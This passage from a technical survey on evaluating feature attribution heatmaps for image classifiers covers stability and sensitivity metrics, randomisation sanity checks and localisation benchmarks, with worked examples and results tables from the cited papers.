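Most of the tests so far change the input and measure how the model's score changes. Two other kinds of metric, both called "sensitivity", measure how the attribution changes. One kind checks whether the attribution is stable, by changing the input slightly and counting a large change in the attribution as a fault. The other checks whether the attribution depends on the model at all, by altering the model and counting a small change in the attribution as a fault. An attribution can have either property without the other.

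### Measures of stability

Write φ(x) for the attribution at input x, and let ε be a small change to the input. The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, for a radius r, is then

max_{‖ε‖≤r} ‖φ(x+ε) − φ(x)‖.

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over random ε. The local Lipschitz estimate compares each change in the attribution with the size of the step that caused it:

sup_{0<‖ε‖≤r} ‖φ(x+ε) − φ(x)‖ / ‖ε‖.

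Relative stability is also a ratio. Its three versions divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output probabilities.

Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity to the Lipschitz estimate because the Lipschitz estimate can be infinite. For example, the gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the gradient of a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, has similar jumps. Between x = 0.01 and a point just below zero, the gradient of |x| changes by 2 over a distance of about 0.01, a ratio of about 200. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, while the max-sensitivity never exceeds 2.

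For their experiments, they sampled 50 random points within a radius of 0.1 around each image and kept the largest change. This can only underestimate the true maximum, and a deliberate search for the worst direction might find a much larger change. They also scaled every attribution to length 1, because halving all the values would otherwise halve the sensitivity. With this scaling, a max-sensitivity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 16° between the two attributions, and 1.15 to about 70°.

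### Why the most stable attribution isn't the best

An attribution that returns the same vector for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, and it scores perfectly on the other measures too. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and call such an attribution vacuous.

An exact attribution, however, can have a poor score, because an accurate attribution for a curved model has to vary with the input. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x² is 2x, which is exactly the slope at every point. Moving the input by r changes the gradient by 2r, so its max-sensitivity is 2r and its Lipschitz estimate is 2. Any constant attribution would be wrong about the slope by at least 2r somewhere between x − r and x + r, because the slope varies by 4r over that range.

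Dividing by the change in the score does not solve the problem. Moving from x = 0 to x = ε changes the score by ε² and the gradient by 2ε, so the ratio, 2/ε, grows without limit as ε shrinks, even though the gradient is exact.

Instability is a warning sign when the attribution varies more than the model does. Suppose the score drops predicted by an attribution differ by 10 between two neighbouring inputs, while the actual drops differ by at most 4. The prediction errors at the two inputs must then add up to at least 6, so at least one is 3 or more. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. Let A be the largest average change in the predicted drop when x moves within the radius, and let B be the sum of the largest average changes in the score at x and at its perturbed version x − I. If A exceeds B, the infidelity somewhere within the radius is at least ((A − B)/2)².

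There is no such excess for x². If the perturbation lowers x by t, the gradient predicts a drop of 2xt, and the actual drop is 2xt − t². Both change by 2rt when x moves by r. Max-sensitivity alone cannot distinguish this justified variation from erratic variation.

### Smoothing an attribution

Yeh and colleagues use a function of two features, a and b, to show why SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input can help. The function roughly follows (a + b)/2, but within each narrow band of inputs only one feature affects the score. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the score from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2 and hardly changes from one point to the next.

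They prove two theorems about smoothing. Let k(x, z) be the weight that the average at x gives to a neighbouring input z, and let φ_k be the smoothed attribution. The first theorem bounds its sensitivity:

SENS(φ_k, x) ≤ ∫ SENS(φ, z) · k(x, z) dz.

The proof applies the triangle inequality. Moving x moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, and the length of the average change in attribution is at most the average length of the changes. The bound is the average sensitivity over the neighbourhood, so smoothing can still make an attribution less stable at a particular point. For |x| at x = 0.15 with r = 0.1, the plain gradient does not change, because every point within 0.1 of x is positive. Averaging the gradient over a radius of 0.2 gives x/0.2 near zero, which changes by 0.5 when x moves to 0.05.

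The second theorem is about infidelity. Write Δ_x(I) for the actual drop at x under the perturbation I, and let e = Iᵀφ(z) − Δ_x(I) be the error from using a neighbour's attribution to predict that drop. Then

INFD(φ_k, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · ∫ INFD(φ, z) · k(x, z) dz,

where C₁ is the largest value over all x of E[(Δ_z − Δ_x)²] / E[e²], and C₂ is the largest value of E_I[(E_z e)²] / E[e²]. C₁ is small if the model's drops vary little between neighbours compared with the errors. C₂ is at most 1 and is small if the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel.

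The condition in the preprint is wrong. It requires C₁ to be at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the factor 1/(1 − 2√C₁) is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5, the theorem would give a negative upper bound for a quantity that cannot be negative. Applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square errors corrects the bound and gives the factor C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which is smaller and valid for every C₁ below 1. Neither version guarantees an improvement. With C₁ = 0.04, the original factor C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) is below 1 only if C₂ is below 0.6.

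Yeh and colleagues also measured the effect of smoothing. In each cell, the first number is without SmoothGrad and the second is with it. Lower is better throughout. The attributions are contributions, and infidelity is measured with square patches.

| Attribution | MNIST: sensitivity | MNIST: infidelity | CIFAR-10: sensitivity | CIFAR-10: infidelity | ImageNet: sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
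| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

They write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. At the precision given, two of the results are unchanged and the rest improved. The improvements in stability on MNIST and ImageNet are large, while most of the improvements in infidelity are modest.

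An attribution with low infidelity can still be unstable. Square had the lowest infidelity on all three datasets. It was also the most stable attribution without smoothing on MNIST (sensitivity 0.24), but the least stable on ImageNet (1.33). Part of that instability may be sampling noise, because Square was estimated from random patches.

More smoothing isn't always better. As the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Choosing the radius by sensitivity alone would therefore select the largest one, even though a smaller radius had lower infidelity.

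### Combining several attributions

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, average the outputs of different methods for the same input. The combined attribution is φ^ω = ∑ ωᵢφⁱ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They choose new weights for every prediction to minimise average sensitivity, infidelity or the sum of the two. They change the definition of stability by replacing the maximum with a mean of squared distances, which makes choosing the weights a quadratic problem with a single best value that standard software can find.

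They prove that the combined score equals the weighted average of the individual scores minus a term that measures how much the attributions differ. That term is never negative, so a mixture cannot do worse than the average. The best mixture also cannot do worse than the best single method, because it can give that method all the weight. In the three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃, with all seven deletions equally likely, the attribution (3, 2, 2) has an infidelity of 8/7 and (4, 1, 1) has 4/7. Mixing them with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 gives (3.75, 1.25, 1.25), which has an infidelity of 1/2.

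On 500 ImageNet photographs, they set the weights with 50 random perturbations per image and tested them on 200 new ones. These are the results for one network, ResNet18:

| Attribution | Average sensitivity | Max-sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.964 | 1.163 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.779 | 0.898 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.483 | 0.611 |
| Equal weights for seven methods | 0.529 | 0.644 |
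| Weights chosen for stability | 0.410 | 0.513 |

The weights chosen for stability gave the best result on all five networks. In a separate comparison on ResNet18 with a different set of methods, weights chosen for stability gave an infidelity of 2.956, slightly worse than SmoothGrad alone at 2.916. Weights chosen for faithfulness gave 2.595, and weights chosen for both criteria gave 2.729.

The optimisation keeps the weights fixed while the input changes, although a new input would get new weights. Rerunning the whole procedure on a slightly altered photograph could therefore change the attribution more than the optimised quantity suggests. Decker and colleagues also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods would carry over to the mixture.

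### Which inputs should have similar attributions?

Sensitivity measures usually compare inputs that are numerically close. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the model may respond to such inputs quite differently. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the attribution changes on those images, the cause may be the model rather than the attribution method.

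Their definition therefore adds a condition on the output. An input x̃ counts as similar to x only if it is within a distance ρ of x and its logit for the predicted class is within δ of x's. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the attribution of x and the attributions of such inputs, and lower is better. To find similar inputs, they train a generative network for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray. The paper's training loss does not match the definition, because it penalises logits that have fallen by less than δ but not those that have fallen further. They report that the generated images still stayed within the limit.

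Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%, and an older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the attribution method and not the model.

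That argument rests on reliability, and an alphabetical ranking of the methods would also be the same for every network. Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar reasons. For f(x) = x², the inputs 1 and −1 have the same output, but their gradients are 2 and −2, and both are exact. A constant attribution also has a perfect OSR. Still, the new condition removes a confound, since few people would expect an attribution to stay the same when the model changes its prediction.

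In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. The evidence is conflicting. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing lowered infidelity, and in Decker and colleagues' comparison on ResNet18, SmoothGrad had a higher faithfulness correlation than integrated gradients (0.444 against 0.312). One possible reason for SmoothGrad's low score in Kiourti and colleagues' experiments is that it normally returns a rate, whereas faithfulness correlation adds up attributions as if they were contributions. Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which they found more faithful, do return contributions.

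### The sensitivity axiom

Unlike stability tests, the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues checks whether an attribution has anything to do with the model. It requires a non-zero attribution for a feature that changes the score by itself, and an attribution of zero for a feature that the model's function does not depend on. Sarpong and Commey list the second requirement as a separate axiom called "dummy".

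No constant attribution can satisfy both parts for every model. If it gives some feature a non-zero value, it violates the second part for any model that ignores the feature. If all its values are zero, it violates the first part for any model that uses a feature. The gradient can violate the first part too, because it is zero wherever the function is flat.

The axiom is a minimal requirement. In the three-feature model, neither part rules out the attribution (1,100,100) at the input (1,1,1), because every feature gets a non-zero value, even though feature 1 matters most. The second part is also hard to apply to a large image classifier, where almost any pixel may affect the score a little.

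### Randomising the model and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether attributions depend on what the model has learned. Their model randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the attributions before and after. The cascading version randomises the network progressively, one layer or block at a time, from the output layer towards the input. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged.

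The data randomisation test compares the attributions of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The networks with shuffled labels were trained until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set, although they could only guess on new images. If a heatmap for a CT scan looks the same when the training diagnoses have been shuffled, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

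The tests used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their attributions changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when passing the gradient back through ReLU units, failed because its attributions barely changed, however many of the model's layers were randomised. Combining it with Grad-CAM also failed. For a network trained on random labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit.

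Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Its output can look like a convincing explanation because the outlined object is often what the classifier should have used. They also show that several attribution methods pick out edges for a simple one-layer convolutional network, which suggests that the edges come partly from the architecture.

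Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After randomisation, the bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

A linear model shows where the resemblance comes from. With the input (10, 1, 0), a zero baseline and the weights (1, 2, 3), the contributions are (10, 2, 0). Changing the weights to (−2, 1, −5) gives (−20, 1, 0). The absolute values keep the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, while the signed rank correlation is −0.5. The last feature gets zero both times because it equals its baseline and cannot contribute in any model. Some of the similarity is therefore correct, but a comparison of absolute values penalises the attribution method for it.

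Yeh and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with a random final layer. The signed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18 for all five attributions. With absolute values they rose to between 0.57 and 0.62 for the gradient, integrated gradients and their smoothed versions, but only to 0.28 for Square.

Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the four networks Decker and colleagues tested it on. Its failure changes how to interpret that stability, because a heatmap that follows the edges in a picture will hardly change when the picture hardly changes, whatever the network has learned.

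However, whether guided backpropagation passes depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary classification tasks, in which a picture typically has one main object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, because they highlighted the relevant object and their heatmaps differed visibly from those for a random network.

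### Objections to randomising layer by layer

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation with three gradient-based methods on two kinds of test. The first two methods did worse than the other three in cascading randomisation, but better when the researchers replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches. Similarly, Decker and colleagues found that guided backpropagation had the best ROAD scores of any single method on ResNet18 when they removed the top 10% or 20% of the pixels.

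One explanation is noise. Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures include the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches A and B, one of its two factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among attributions with fixed patch means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. An attribution made of random numbers can therefore get an almost perfect score. Running it twice on the same network would expose it, but the gradient of a deep ReLU network also resembles noise, and it is the same on every run.

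The other explanation is that randomisation leaves part of the model intact, so a faithful attribution should stay partly the same. There are three reasons for this:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, nothing above them can use it. Its attribution should be close to zero before and after the upper layers become random.
- Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.
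- Strongly active units tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. Take two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. Under their theorem, the weaker group matches or exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group at most about 3% of the time.

Suppose that in the three-feature model, 3·z₁ reaches the output through a skip connection, and the layer to be randomised computes 2·z₂·z₃. If randomisation changes the weight from 2 to −1, the Shapley values change from (3,1,1) to (3,−0.5,−0.5). The value for feature 1 should remain 3, so a method that changed it would be wrong even if it scored better on the test.

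Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how similar the explanations remain, and recommend treating the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check. They concede that their comparison is imperfect, because blurring alters the input just as randomisation alters the model. But the blurring test at least uses the trained model that people want to understand.

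### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes, instead of comparing attributions for similarity. Hedström et al. (2023) report in an earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, that both tests are more reliable than the original.

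Efficient MPRT addresses the objection about noise, since an attribution that already looks like noise can't become much more complex. It also randomises the whole network at once, so the lower half doesn't stay trained. But the test assumes that a random network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. Complexity is commonly measured by how evenly the attribution is spread over the features. If a trained model computes z₁ + z₂ + z₃, its exact attribution at (1,1,1) is (1,1,1), which is already as even as possible. Random weights of 2, −0.3 and 0.4 give a less even attribution, so complexity falls and a correct method gets a poor score.

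### What passing and failing establish

Passing a randomisation test shows that the attribution changes when the model does, which rules out an edge detector, but it does not show that the attribution highlights the right features. For example, a method could compute exact Shapley values and then always assign feature 1's value to feature 2, feature 2's to feature 3 and feature 3's to feature 1. This method would get the same result as the correct Shapley values in any randomisation test based on correlation, for any model, because reordering two lists in the same way does not change the correlation between them.

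Researchers sometimes conclude more from a pass than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in heatmaps, applies the cascading test with absolute rank correlations. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The same reasoning would support that conclusion equally well for the shuffled Shapley values.

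A clear failure on a randomisation test is more informative than a pass. If randomisation completely changes a network's behaviour but the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap cannot help anyone debug that network. Before drawing this conclusion, an evaluator should compare signed attributions where the sign has a meaning, and check how much the outputs changed. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the heatmaps for the correct class barely changed, but the outputs had not changed much either.

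## When does overlap with the right image region say something about the model?

Anyone who sees a heatmap for a photograph of a cow will probably check whether the bright part lies on the cow. Localisation metrics quantify this check by measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a region that an annotator marked in advance, usually a box around the object or its exact outline (a mask). Unlike deletion and randomisation tests, they don't require altering the image or the model. But the marked region only shows where the object is, and the model may have used something else.

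### The metrics

Let G be the marked region, |G| its number of pixels and N the number of pixels in the image. The evaluator reduces the attribution to one non-negative number aₚ for each pixel p, for example by taking absolute values or by setting negative values to zero. Let T_k be the set of the k pixels with the highest aₚ.

- The pointing game looks only at the highest pixel. A pixel inside G is a hit and any other is a miss, and the score over many images is hits / (hits + misses).
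- Top-k intersection is the share of the top k pixels that lie inside the region, |T_k ∩ G| / k.
- Relevance rank accuracy is top-k intersection with k = |G|. A perfect score means that the top pixels fill the region exactly.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution inside the region, ∑_{p∈G} aₚ / ∑ₚ aₚ. The energy-based pointing game uses the same ratio.
- Intersection over union (IoU) selects the set B of all pixels above some threshold and equals |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|.

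Several of these metrics are closely related. With k = 1, top-k intersection is the pointing game. If B consists of the top |G| pixels and the rank accuracy is r, the intersection has r·|G| pixels and the union has (2 − r)·|G|, so the IoU is r/(2 − r). This increases with r, so IoU and rank accuracy put heatmaps of the same image in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), partly because it needs little processing of the heatmap. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses a later version that also counts a point up to 15 pixels outside the object as a hit. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) follows earlier work that found the original too forgiving, and scores every point above a threshold.

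### What chance alone achieves

A uniformly random point hits G with probability g = |G|/N, the share of the image that the region covers, so its expected pointing-game score over a dataset is the average of g. A randomly shuffled heatmap has the same expected score on top-k intersection, rank accuracy and mass accuracy. Each value is equally likely to land on any pixel, so G gets an expected share g of the top pixels and of the total attribution.

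If a random selection covers a share b of the image and the region covers a share g, their intersection is about bg and their union is about b + g − bg. When b = g, the IoU, by contrast, is about g/(2 − g), or 0.42 for a region that covers 59% of the image. Selecting the whole image gives a higher IoU of g, here 0.59.

Scoring details can considerably change the probability of a random hit. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 50 × 50 box covers 5% of the area, but a tolerance of 15 pixels around the box raises that probability to 12%.

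A random point is also a weak baseline, because the object is often in the middle of a photograph. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* therefore included a baseline that always points at the centre, and Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that such a baseline performs well. A heatmap with a fixed bright spot in the centre could do well in the pointing game.

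The size of the object also affects comparisons between methods. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combine heatmaps from several layers of a network in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. This improved the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. They attribute the difference to resolution, because a heatmap from a late layer has one value per coarse cell and cannot locate anything smaller than that cell. The metric may also contribute, because chance scores are higher for large objects, which leaves less room for improvement.

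### The hidden premise

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity because they compare a heatmap with a ground-truth mask. But the mask shows where the object is, and it is ground truth for the attribution only if the model relies on the marked region and on nothing outside it. IoU also requires that the model use the whole region. If the region covers 40% of the image and the model uses only a quarter of that region, a heatmap that marks exactly the part the model uses scores 0.25, while one that highlights the entire image scores 0.4.

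The premise is often false for real classifiers. Arras and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

Suppose the three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃ detects cows. Feature 1 is the grass, feature 2 is the cow's head and feature 3 is its body. The annotator marks the cow, so G = {2,3} and the chance level is 2/3.

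| Attribution | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,1,1), Shapley values | miss | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| (3,2,2), occlusion | miss | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| (0,0,5) | hit | 1 | 0.5 or 1, depending on the tie |

Both reasonable attributions score below chance on every metric because they correctly give the grass the most weight. The attribution (0,0,5) gives the grass no weight, yet it scores a hit in the pointing game and has perfect mass accuracy.

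A localisation score depends on both the model and the attribution method. If we already trust the attribution, a low score is evidence that the model uses the background, which is useful to know when debugging it. A low score is evidence against the attribution if we already know that the model uses only the marked region.

### Grids of images

Combining several photographs into one image can make the premise more plausible. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) describe a test of this kind, the grid pointing game, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. The grid contains photographs of different classes, and the score for a class is the share of the positive attribution that falls in its cell. Despite the game's name, this score is a mass accuracy. A flat heatmap scores 1/n² on an n × n grid, which is 0.25 for the 2 × 2 grids they used. They chose only photographs that the network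 had classified with at least 99% confidence.

The background now belongs to the correct cell, so if the network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful heatmap is not penalised for highlighting it. But other cells can also contain evidence for the class. Grass under a sheep in the next cell, for example, can raise the score for "cow". In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two dogs of different breeds shared simple features and the second dog influenced the score for the first, so a heatmap that highlighted both was not clearly wrong.

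Their DiFull setting removes this doubt by cutting the connections between cells. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for one cell therefore cannot depend on pixels in another, so any attribution outside the correct cell is definitely an error. Rao, Böhle and Schiele note in the extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), that deleting pixels gives no such guarantee, since the deleted patch can itself influence the network.

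DiPart keeps the separate heads but sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers together, as an ordinary network would. A head can then respond to parts of other cells that lie within its receptive field, the area of the image that affects it, so the guarantee is only partial. In practice the two settings gave similar results.

Both settings repeat the top-left cell's class in the bottom-right cell. A method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not the score depends on it, will highlight both cells. Grad-CAM did this because it weights each feature map (the outputs of one filter at all positions) by the gradient averaged over those positions. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 on each of two dogs, and the score for the first dog has a gradient of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the heatmap is (1/2, 1/2), and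 half of it lies on a dog that had no influence on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the correct (1, 0). Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average, avoided the error.

The gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but they could hardly fail, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero. The test also doesn't measure how a method distributes attribution within the correct cell, so a heatmap that coloured the whole cell evenly would pass. Rao and colleagues describe a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient.

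On the ordinary grid, the same methods did badly when applied to the input pixels, and were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. The scoring rule can produce this result by itself, because it ignores negative values. Suppose the contributions in the correct cell are +5 and −2, and those in another cell are +4 and −4. The score is only 5/9, even though the other cell has no net effect. Summing the contributions in each cell first gives 3 and 0, which raises the score to 1. Blurring a heatmap has a similar effect to this summing. After enough blurring, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM. Blurring did not help gradient × input on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the signals between layers.

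Grad-CAM's usual advantage also depends on the layer where evaluators apply it. It normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input at that layer too, both methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

The 2023 study found the same trends on seven convolutional networks. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored highest overall, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. Such settings can credit pixels that have no influence. For example, a network could have two hidden units, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂, and the output s = u − v. For non-negative inputs, the output is always x₁, so x₂ has no influence. A rule that follows only positive contributions passes the whole score to u and then divides it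 between x₁ and x₂. If both inputs are 3, each gets 1.5. Rao and colleagues warn that LRP could credit disconnected regions in the same way if someone rewrote the network in an equivalent form.

### Questions about one object

In Arras and colleagues' benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, the relevant region changes with the question, even when the image stays the same. The benchmark's 10,000 computer-generated images each show 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene also supplies exact masks. A single object determines the answer to each of the 39,761 simple questions. An edge detector or a fixed bright spot can't do well on these, because neither depends on the question.

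The design guarantees that the grey surface carries no information about the answer, except for shadows, which may reveal an object's shape but are not included in the masks. However, the network may have to use the other objects to find the right one. Arras and colleagues tested whether it still focuses mainly on the target by using questions about colour, whose answers are visible only there. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, and the other methods also scored similarly on both sets. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses mainly on the target whatever the question. This reasoning is partly circular, because it uses attributions to confirm the assumption behind a test of attributions.

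These are average scores for correctly answered simple questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects | Rank accuracy, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

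Attribution on the grey surface is probably an error, so low scores in the "all objects" column count against a method. Attribution on an object other than the target is harder to judge. Integrated gradients put 97% of its attribution on objects but only 71% on the target. The 26% on other objects may be an error, or it may reflect comparisons that the network makes.

Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests and guided backpropagation failed them, whereas here guided backpropagation does far better than Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction, but the two results are compatible. An edge detector would spread its attribution over all the objects, while guided backpropagation gave the target about 80% of the attribution that fell on objects (0.58 of 0.72). Its attribution clearly depended on the question,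 just as it highlighted the relevant object in the later sanity checks with several objects per picture. Grad-CAM's low score may partly reflect its coarse resolution, since its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 on large objects, level with the gradient.

All these scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of merging the three colour channels, then reported whichever scored highest on this benchmark. These choices can change a score more than the choice of method does. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with black. The merging rules that worked best for mass accuracy square the attribution values, which makes any heatmap look more concentrated. If the target has a value of 3 and two other pixels have 1 each, squaring raises the target's share from 3/5 to 9/11. LRP's best variant used a rule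 that follows only positive contributions, and such rules can credit irrelevant inputs.

The benchmark also has 100,000 complex questions, for which the correct region is debatable. Arras and colleagues made several masks for each. On questions that did not involve counting, the same integrated gradients heatmaps had a mass accuracy of 0.67 when the mask contained only the objects that the question singles out, and 0.87 when it contained every object involved in working out the answer.

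### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object masks. ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network. The other seven are vision transformers and related designs, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image.

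For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues drew the smallest box around each mask. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so the game hardly distinguished between them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer the energy-based version with the exact masks, which cover 18% of the image on average. None of the six methods they scored this way exceeded 0.60 on any network.

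Each cell below shows the pointing-game score with boxes, then the energy-based score with masks. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, and VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.44 |
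| ViT-B/16 (attention across the whole image) | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.29 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention, a cheaper form) | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Chance | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

A perfect pointing-game score on Swin-B thus goes with only about half of the attribution on the object. But the energy-based version changes both the region and the quantity measured. Its lower chance level comes from the region alone, so an ordinary pointing game with masks would have the same chance level. The two versions can also differ in which methods fail. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ scores below chance in the pointing game but well above chance in the energy-based version, where it even scores higher than VarGrad.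 Its highest pixel was often off the object, although much of the remaining attribution was on it.

Results depend strongly on the architecture. Grad-CAM does well on the first three networks in the table and fails on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which lets every position in the last layer take in information from the whole image. They measured flatter features in that layer than in Swin-B (a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56, on 20 images), so Grad-CAM's peak can easily land off the object. The methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Near-ties in the saturated scores may account for some of this disagreement. The networks also differ in size as well as architecture, ranging from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

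The other metrics in the benchmark also depended on the network. The max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, because its formula divides by a quantity that can be close to zero. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09, but its pointing-game score of 0.64 was barely above chance.

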